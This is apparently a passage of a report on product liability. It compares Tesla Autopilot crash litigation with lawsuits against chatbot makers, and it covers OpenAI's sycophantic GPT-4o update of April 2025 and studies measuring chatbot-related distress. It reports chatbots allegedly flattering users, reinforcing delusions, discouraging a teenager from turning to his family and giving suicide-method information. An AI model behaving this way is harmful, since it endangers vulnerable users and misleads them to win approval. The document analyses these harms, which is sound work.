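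- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual said that its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee switch it on elsewhere.
- Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on using Autopilot.
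- Autopilot should have warned McGee or braked once the car had detected the obstacles.

They also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about Autopilot's limits and had encouraged overconfidence through the product's name and Elon Musk's public statements.

Tesla blamed McGee alone. He admitted that stopping at signs was his job, and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. But McGee also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Judge Beth Bloom ruled in June 2025 that a jury should decide the claims about design and warnings.

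On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's family and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

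Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the region, and the case was still pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

In the appeal, Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The current punitive award is nearly five times Tesla's $43 million share but only about 1.6 times the full $129 million, so a three-times limit would reduce it only if based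 on Tesla's share.

Tesla has settled most similar cases before a jury could decide them. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Bloom had dismissed a related claim in the Benavides case because the victims were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said.

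### Garcia, Raine and the later chatbot suits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, the chatbot service that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded after leaving Google. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the service had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot that presented itself as a real person, and that the company had released it to children without adequate safeguards.

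On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in a conversation. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. Both rulings were preliminary and do not bind other courts. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

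Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that Adam was at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times.

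More suits followed. In November 2025, for example, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleged that ChatGPT had caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases for pretrial handling (the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves. The cases came from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, and are now in San Francisco (Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*).

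Handling the cases together lets one judge settle shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each family would still have to prove what caused its own loss. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families as still learning whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and is seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable too (Stan (2026), *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also object to OpenAI's collection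 of children's data, and Iowa has added a claim over its testing of autonomous agents.

These state suits avoid much of the difficulty that families face, because under consumer protection law a state can generally seek penalties for a misleading safety claim without proving that the claim led to a particular death.

Florida has taken different positions on Autopilot and ChatGPT. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that has contributed to suicides and mass shootings. Five weeks after suing OpenAI, he asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict against Tesla, arguing that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. A lawyer could reconcile the two positions, since the driver in the Tesla case admitted fault, but the argument about innovation would also help OpenAI.

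In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A newer investigation is more threatening. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

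### Product or service

A person injured by a product can often sue under strict liability, which requires proof that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Someone injured by a service usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider failed to take reasonable care.

Nobody in the Benavides case had to argue about whether a Model S was a product, and Tesla sold the Autopilot software as part of the car. It is less obvious that ChatGPT is a product, because people use it through a website or an app, often for free, and its text is different for each user.

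California courts have been divided over similar software. A judge hearing *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023) tentatively ruled that the plaintiffs could proceed by alleging that Uber's app was a product, though they would later have to support this with evidence. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected product liability claims against social media companies but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence.

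Kuhl's ruling suggests that OpenAI could win the argument about products and still face trial. Families have prepared for this by claiming both product liability and negligence in the suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. If they lost on strict liability, their cases would be harder, because they would then have to show what a reasonably careful chatbot company would have done.

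### Defect

Florida courts use two tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe.

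The Benavides plaintiffs could point to General Motors' Super Cruise as a real alternative, since it used geofencing, which prevents drivers from switching a system on outside approved roads. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that its design matched industry guidance, which let the driver decide when to use a Level 2 system.

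Business groups supporting Tesla make a broader objection. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that geofencing, camera-based driver monitoring and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane were not standard in 2019. It adds that more sensitive braking could cause crashes by making cars stop for dangers that aren't there. The objection is strong for braking but much weaker for geofencing, because another carmaker was already selling it and a driver can still drive manually on a country road where Autopilot refuses to start.

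An alternative chatbot could check users' ages, end conversations about suicide, alert a parent, or stop imitating affection, but these designs are hard to evaluate. Ending every conversation about suicide might leave someone with nobody to talk to, and alerting parents might deter a teenager from asking for help. A court would need evidence about how each design affects many users, and rival companies have not settled on an approach that the court could treat as normal.

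The consumer-expectations test may suit the families better. Jurors can decide without technical training whether parents would expect a homework helper to discuss methods of suicide with their child. OpenAI can answer that it published warnings and rules of use, much as Tesla relied on its manual. The Benavides jury still found Tesla liable, partly because the plaintiffs could contrast those warnings with its advertising. The attorneys general are now making a similar argument about OpenAI's safety claims.

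### Causation when a person makes the final decision

In both kinds of case, the maker can say that a person made the decision that led to the harm. Tesla's critics had to show why McGee's inattention was partly Tesla's fault. Cummings argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent, but conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot.

Bloom decided that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility. They needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash. The law allows an injury to have several such causes, so the jury could blame both McGee and Tesla. Marquette University Law School commented that the verdict should warn Tesla that blaming the driver may no longer be enough.

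The events after McGee looked away involved simple physics, so experts could calculate the car's speed, determine when it detected the Tahoe and estimate whether braking would have prevented the deaths and injuries. They could also repeat the crash. Bloom excluded Tesla's daytime braking demonstrations but admitted its night-time tests, including a reconstruction of the collision.

An expert can send a dead user's messages to the same model, if the company has kept it, but this shows only how the model behaves. The conversation can't be repeated with the user, so the test can't show whether they would have lived if the model had answered differently. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which relieves the defendant of responsibility unless the defendant had a duty to prevent it or caused the person's mental state.

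The families' best answer is that the harm was foreseeable, because a maker that can predict a dangerous reaction to its product has a weaker claim that the user alone caused the harm. In this respect the alleged 377 flagged messages in the Raine case resemble McGee's 23 strikeouts. If the number is right, OpenAI's software, like Tesla's, repeatedly detected a problem, and the company let the user continue.

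People who talk to a chatbot about suicide may already be ill or in distress, so a death soon afterward is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of conversations with ChatGPT, say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. OpenAI has not been able to test those claims at trial, and the absence of another known cause would still not prove that ChatGPT was responsible.

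Bystanders make stronger plaintiffs than users. Benavides had never agreed to Tesla's warnings or chosen to rely on Autopilot, so Tesla could blame McGee but not her. In most chatbot suits the injured person is the user, and a defence lawyer can question the user's choices. In a few claims, such as Florida's allegations about mass shootings, the victims had never used the chatbot, but the causal chain is even longer because a user had to decide to attack them.

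Chatbot plaintiffs have one advantage over Autopilot plaintiffs: a family with access to the user's account can read the full conversations, while getting a car's records usually requires the manufacturer's cooperation. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. The judge penalised Tesla for what she called "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports.

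Data from a car can also help its maker. The NTSB found that the driver in the 2026 crash into a Texas house had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A chat log can show what a model wrote just as reliably, but not what the user was thinking.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook. Tesla could not use this defence over a crash, because Autopilot is Tesla's own product rather than information provided by someone else.

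Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content that it helped to create, even in part, and a company whose model composes a new reply seems to do that. A chatbot company could still argue that its model only rearranges text from its training data and responds to what the user typed. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, but OpenAI listed it among its defences against the Raines. According to Stan, courts had rejected the defence for chatbots by June 2026.

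An earlier case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), also limits the immunity. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed, and in 2017 three young men died in a car crash after one of them used it at over 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let two families sue because they objected to the filter's design rather than to anything a user had published. Families suing chatbot makers make a similar argument when they focus on age checks, memory or simulated affection.

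Free speech is a harder issue because it could protect even text the company created. American courts have refused to hold musicians and game publishers liable for suicides that families linked to a song or a role-playing game. Character.AI cited such cases and argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights but was not convinced that the words a language model strings together are speech. An appeals court might disagree. Users read chatbot replies for their ideas, and it would be strange if a government could freely censor those replies because a machine chose the words. But ruling that the output is speech would not necessarily end the cases. The families could still argue that the company should have checked a child's age or stopped a conversation after repeated danger signs, without asking a court to ban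 any opinion.

The plaintiffs in the Autopilot lawsuits complained mainly about how the car behaved. Tesla's words mattered only as evidence of what drivers had reason to believe, and free speech gives little protection to misleading advertising. A chatbot's behaviour consists of producing words, so its maker has a constitutional free speech argument that a carmaker lacks.

### Who pays

Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry insurance, as European countries do. After an ordinary crash, the victim claims against the driver's insurer and doesn't have to explain how the car's software works. But the required cover is often small, and in 2019 Florida did not require most drivers to insure against injuring other people. A severely injured victim with losses of $129 million has a strong reason to look for a defendant as rich as Tesla.

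When there is no driver, the company that runs the car takes on the driver's liability. California requires operators of driverless cars to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. Mercedes accepts responsibility for crashes while its Level 3 system is driving. Britain has passed a law under which the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the maker.

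No comparable law requires chatbot companies to carry insurance, and some insurers are avoiding the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. A business whose policy contains one would have to buy special cover or pay for any harm its chatbot caused. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower.

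Insurers also have an interest in the Tesla appeal, and a trade association whose members write nearly 63% of American property and casualty insurance joined the Chamber's brief. Insurance would not cover most of the award, because Florida does not let companies insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids some of the arguments that have occupied American courts. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states had to write it into national law. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Companies are strictly liable for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data.

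The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

Under the directive, the fault of a third party, such as the driver, does not reduce a maker's liability to the victim. In a European version of the Benavides case, Tesla could therefore owe the victims all of their $129 million in losses, instead of 33%, and would have to pursue McGee for his share. But the directive provides no punitive damages, so Tesla would avoid the $200 million that made up most of the American award. European courts also tend to value injuries much lower than American juries do.

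Under the directive's introductory text, information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A chatbot company could therefore argue that a harmful answer is only information. A family suing the company would reply that the software that produced the answer was defective. Conway drew a similar distinction between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it, and European courts will have to decide how it applies to chatbots.

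Claimants will also still find it difficult to prove causation when the harm came through a person's own decision. A presumption helps a claimant who cannot see inside a neural network, but it does not show why a person acted. A court may also reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The new rules largely do not cover existing versions of ChatGPT, because they were already on the market, but OpenAI releases new models often enough that this will not matter for long.

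### Launch dates and the fear of lawsuits

None of the companies in these cases had to face a verdict before its product was widely used.

| Product | Public launch | Suit | Time from launch to suit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | October 2015 | Benavides, April 2021 | 5½ years | Verdict in August 2025, under appeal |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | Garcia, October 2024 | about 2 years | Settled in January 2026 |
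| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Raine, August 2025 | 2¾ years | No verdict |

Tesla had sold Autopilot for almost ten years before the verdict in the Benavides suit, which was not the first over the system. Lawsuits therefore did not directly block deployment, though fear of them may have slowed it.

The clearest documented changes came after launch, when millions of people were already using the products. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Both companies also faced pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

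There is less evidence that expected liability delayed a chatbot. Google's executives worried about safety and reputation when they withheld LaMDA, and a reputation for causing harm can lead to lawsuits. But the accounts of that decision, and of OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT, do not describe either company delaying a launch to get legal advice about injuries. In 2022 no American court had decided whether a chatbot was a product or whether Section 230 protected it. That uncertainty may have worried a cautious company, but it also meant companies had no costly precedent to fear.

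Tesla's choices are easier to connect with liability, because its defence and its design both relied on the driver being responsible. The driver had to decide where Autopilot was safe to use, so Tesla did not have to restrict it to certain roads. The driver also had to watch the road, so Tesla did not consider the system defective if it missed a parked car.

Keeping the driver responsible also saved Tesla money even when it lost. Because McGee bore 67% of the fault, Tesla owed about $86 million less in compensation. If the car had been driverless and a jury had blamed only Tesla, the company would have owed three times as much compensation, before any punitive damages. In many other cases, Tesla could settle privately or win by persuading a jury that the driver was to blame.

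The $243 million verdict comes to about $120 for each of the roughly two million cars in Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall. Tesla once charged $8,000 for Full Self-Driving, so one such verdict would not make driver assistance unprofitable, but a long series of them might. Electrek estimates the claims against Tesla at up to $14.5 billion, or about $7,100 for each of those cars, although plaintiffs rarely receive everything they demand.

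The Chamber predicts that manufacturers will abandon safety technology if the Benavides verdict stands. Tesla's conduct since August 2025 gives little support to that prediction, because the company kept selling FSD in the United States and launched it in several more countries within a few months. Tesla may be unusually willing to take risks, though, and a smaller company could not survive a $243 million award. Tesla has also sought protection from liability. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, and a lobbying firm that represents Tesla recently registered to work on the issue there.

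The most direct evidence of how liability affected driverless cars comes from companies that accepted it voluntarily. In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full responsibility whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Ten years later Volvo had still not put such a car on sale. Mercedes did launch one, but only for slow motorway traffic. Being willing to pay for crashes was evidently not enough without a car that rarely crashed, though liability probably gave Mercedes a reason to keep the permitted conditions narrow.

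The routine cost of liability also looks manageable for a safe robotaxi. If an ordinary driver pays $800 a year for liability insurance and drives 12,000 miles, that is about 7 cents a mile, or 35 cents for a five-mile ride. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, which should reduce that cost, although juries may award more against a subsidiary of Alphabet than against a private driver. A car that crashed often would be far more expensive to insure, so liability adds to the pressure for reliability, which had already delayed driverless cars.

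## The GPT-4o update of 2025 and how chatbot harm is counted

The families suing chatbot makers have described individual deaths, but these cases cannot show how often chatbots harm people. OpenAI has far more data than any family, but in April 2025 it still released a faulty model to hundreds of millions of users after most of its own tests had gone well.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

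The fault came from training, in which OpenAI adjusts a model to produce replies that score highly on reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

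Some invented scores show how giving more weight to user approval can favor flattery. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5.

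OpenAI checked the model in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it "slightly off" |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

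None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI had partly trained the model to win users' approval and then used their approval to judge it. The trial may also have been too short. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the model were warm and eager to build a relationship, and others were cold and formal. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging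 on a 100-point scale in the first session, but the gap had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth. Warmth is not the same as flattery, but the result suggests that first impressions overstate how much people will like an ingratiating chatbot later.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering version was therefore in use for five days at most.

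OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, but users noticed them. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that several journalists looking to cover the problem had contacted him by 30 April (Willison, 2025). The flattery was easy to spot because it appeared in ordinary conversations, and users could post examples. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch. No regulator had ordered the withdrawal or the new tests.

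### Why serious harm comes to light late

A fault that affects a few vulnerable people over many weeks is much harder to notice. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). In the autumn before her death, her parents thought her anxiety came from looking for a job.

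A car crash happens at a particular time and place and usually leaves a damaged vehicle and a police report, but harm from a chatbot may develop gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, considers conversations of thousands of messages a risk factor. A reviewer who reads only one reply from such a conversation may find nothing wrong with it.

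The chatbot's maker has access to the whole conversation, but someone still has to review it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Automatic warnings can also fail, as Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

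Outsiders also lack the numbers to calculate a rate of harm for ChatGPT. They would need to know how many people it harmed and how much people used it, but OpenAI holds both the conversations in which harm might show up and the total number of conversations. Insurance researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the company had to report its crashes and volunteered its mileage.

### What OpenAI's distress figures measure

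OpenAI published some of this information on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates the percentage of users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so these percentages represent large numbers of people.

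| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, if there are 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

These rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a reliable yearly figure, since the same people may appear in more than one week.

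The counts may also include many false alarms. Suppose that 0.1% of users, or 800,000 people, are really planning suicide, and that OpenAI's software detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags only 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 by mistake, so almost half of the 1.2 million alarms would be false. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

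Even a perfect count would measure distress among users, many of whom would have been distressed without ChatGPT. In surveys, more than 1% of American adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. Distressed people also seek out chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, and almost half of those in severe distress do.

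To estimate harm, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT's users with otherwise similar people who did not use it. If *N* people use the product, *r*₁ is their yearly risk of some injury and *r*₀ is the risk they would have had without it, the number of extra injuries is:

*N* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

OpenAI's figures help estimate *r*₁ but not *r*₀. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, and national death statistics could not reveal either effect.

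A randomised trial could in principle show whether a chatbot increases suicides, but it would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise at the usual level of confidence, researchers would have to follow about 37 million people for a year, half of them without the chatbot. Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with road deaths.

OpenAI could more easily compare two versions of ChatGPT, since it already gives different versions to different users in its trials. It could check whether people who received the flattering model later showed more signs of delusion than people who did not. OpenAI reported no such comparison in its two accounts of the April update. The comparison would miss anything users did not tell ChatGPT, and linking conversations to medical records would create a serious privacy problem.

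The October announcement also leaves out how often ChatGPT responded badly to people in danger. OpenAI says it reduced inadequate responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%, but gives neither the old rate nor the new one. In deliberately difficult test conversations, its newest model met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that these tests do not represent ordinary use, so the 9% failure rate cannot be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people received a poor answer.

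### What studies of users have found

Surveys show that heavy users of AI are more depressed than other people, but they don't show whether the depression or the heavy use came first. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20,000 people. Daily users had 30% higher odds of reporting moderate depression, according to Harvard Kennedy School.

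*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, followed people over time. It used survey data to imitate a randomised trial, statistically matching people who used AI several times a week with similar people who used it less. On a 27-point depression scale, the frequent users ended up 0.18 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. The interval rules out a large average effect in either direction. But only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, and people who had become seriously ill may have been less likely to return. The researchers do not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

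Kirk and colleagues ran a randomised trial, so differences between their groups are unlikely to reflect who chose to use a chatbot. After four weeks, participants' emotional health was the same whether they had used the warm or the cold version, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations and an interval of 0.05 either way. Participants assigned to discuss their feelings ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those assigned to discuss politics, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that these participants missed a benefit rather than were harmed.

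The warm versions did make people more attached. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a sign of developing dependency. The study lasted four weeks, which may be too short to see the later effects.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports another trial, in which participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports worse results over a longer period. Among people who already used Character.AI, those who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower well-being about a year later, apparently because they spent less time with other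 people. But the study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so loneliness may have caused some of the chatbot use, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

These studies measure typical users, but the lawsuits concern rare disasters, for which the best evidence comes from hospital records. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of patients' records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for terms such as "ChatGPT". Three of the researchers read the notes to identify psychosis linked to chatbot use. They found 28 such patients among the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, which is 0.013%, or about eight a year.

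*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of those cases and had rarely triggered new ones. The researchers also pointed out that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released the original GPT-4o in May 2024, which may implicate the model's sycophancy in general, not just the five-day update. But about 57% of the study period fell after that date, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. Far more people were also using ChatGPT by then, and doctors had become more likely to ask about it. The timing is therefore only weak evidence against GPT-4o.

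A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed, most often by reinforcing delusions. It also found 32 who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as to understand their symptoms. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg" because his team could find only those that staff had recorded. Torous, who is more sceptical, expected a wave of patients in his Boston clinic after reading news reports about "AI psychosis", but it never came.

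Both could be right, since the problem may be rare even if doctors overlook most cases. Neither set of records shows what would have happened to the patients without a chatbot, as the Danish researchers acknowledge.

Chatbot replies can also be tested directly. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Network), researchers tested three versions of ChatGPT with prompts that a person with psychosis might write, and all three often responded inappropriately. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at recognising distress but often fail to refer users to help. Such tests can identify a dangerous design before anyone is hurt, but they cannot measure how many users are injured by bad replies.

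### What incident databases capture

According to a review of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (October 2025), there was no known systematic monitoring of them. Voluntary databases fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to monitor the news for incidents.

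These collections show what kinds of failure have occurred, and engineers can search them for precedents, but they are much less useful for counting how often chatbots hurt people. A death enters the record if a family finds the conversations, connects them with the death and talks to a lawyer or a journalist. A user who loses a month of sleep will almost never appear. The number of entries can therefore rise because reporters have become more interested, even if chatbots are hurting people no more often than before.

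The entries can also be misleading. The OECD's monitor logged the Danish research as an incident titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). According to its automatic explanation, chatbot use had "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, although the Danish team had stressed that it had not proved causation. The entry covers 38 patients but counts as one incident, as would a well-publicised lawsuit over one patient.

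Real cases often don't fit into such a record. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man treated for drug-induced mania and concludes that a chatbot reinforced his delusions but was only one of several causes. A database can include or omit his case, but it has no good way to count a chatbot's partial contribution to an injury. American carmakers avoid this problem in their crash reports to NHTSA because they must include any qualifying crash in which the driving automation was running, whether or not it was to blame.

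### Low visibility or low harm

ChatGPT kept growing after the worst cases became public. The Raine family's lawsuit received wide attention in August 2025, and OpenAI published its distress figures that October. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then and more than a billion active users by July 2026. This suggests that secrecy was not the main reason chatbots spread, although growth might have been faster without the publicity.

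The studies suggest a simpler explanation, that most chatbot users come to little or no measurable harm. A typical user who saw everyone's conversations with ChatGPT would probably still find it useful, just as people who know about road deaths keep driving.

This evidence is much weaker for rare, severe harm. Even if nobody in a trial of 2,028 people had a crisis, the method Kalra and Paddock used for cars shows that the true risk could be as high as about 1 in 700. Among 800 million users, that would be more than a million people. The hospital records suggest that severe cases are far rarer than this, but they include only people who reached a doctor and whose chatbot use somebody wrote down.

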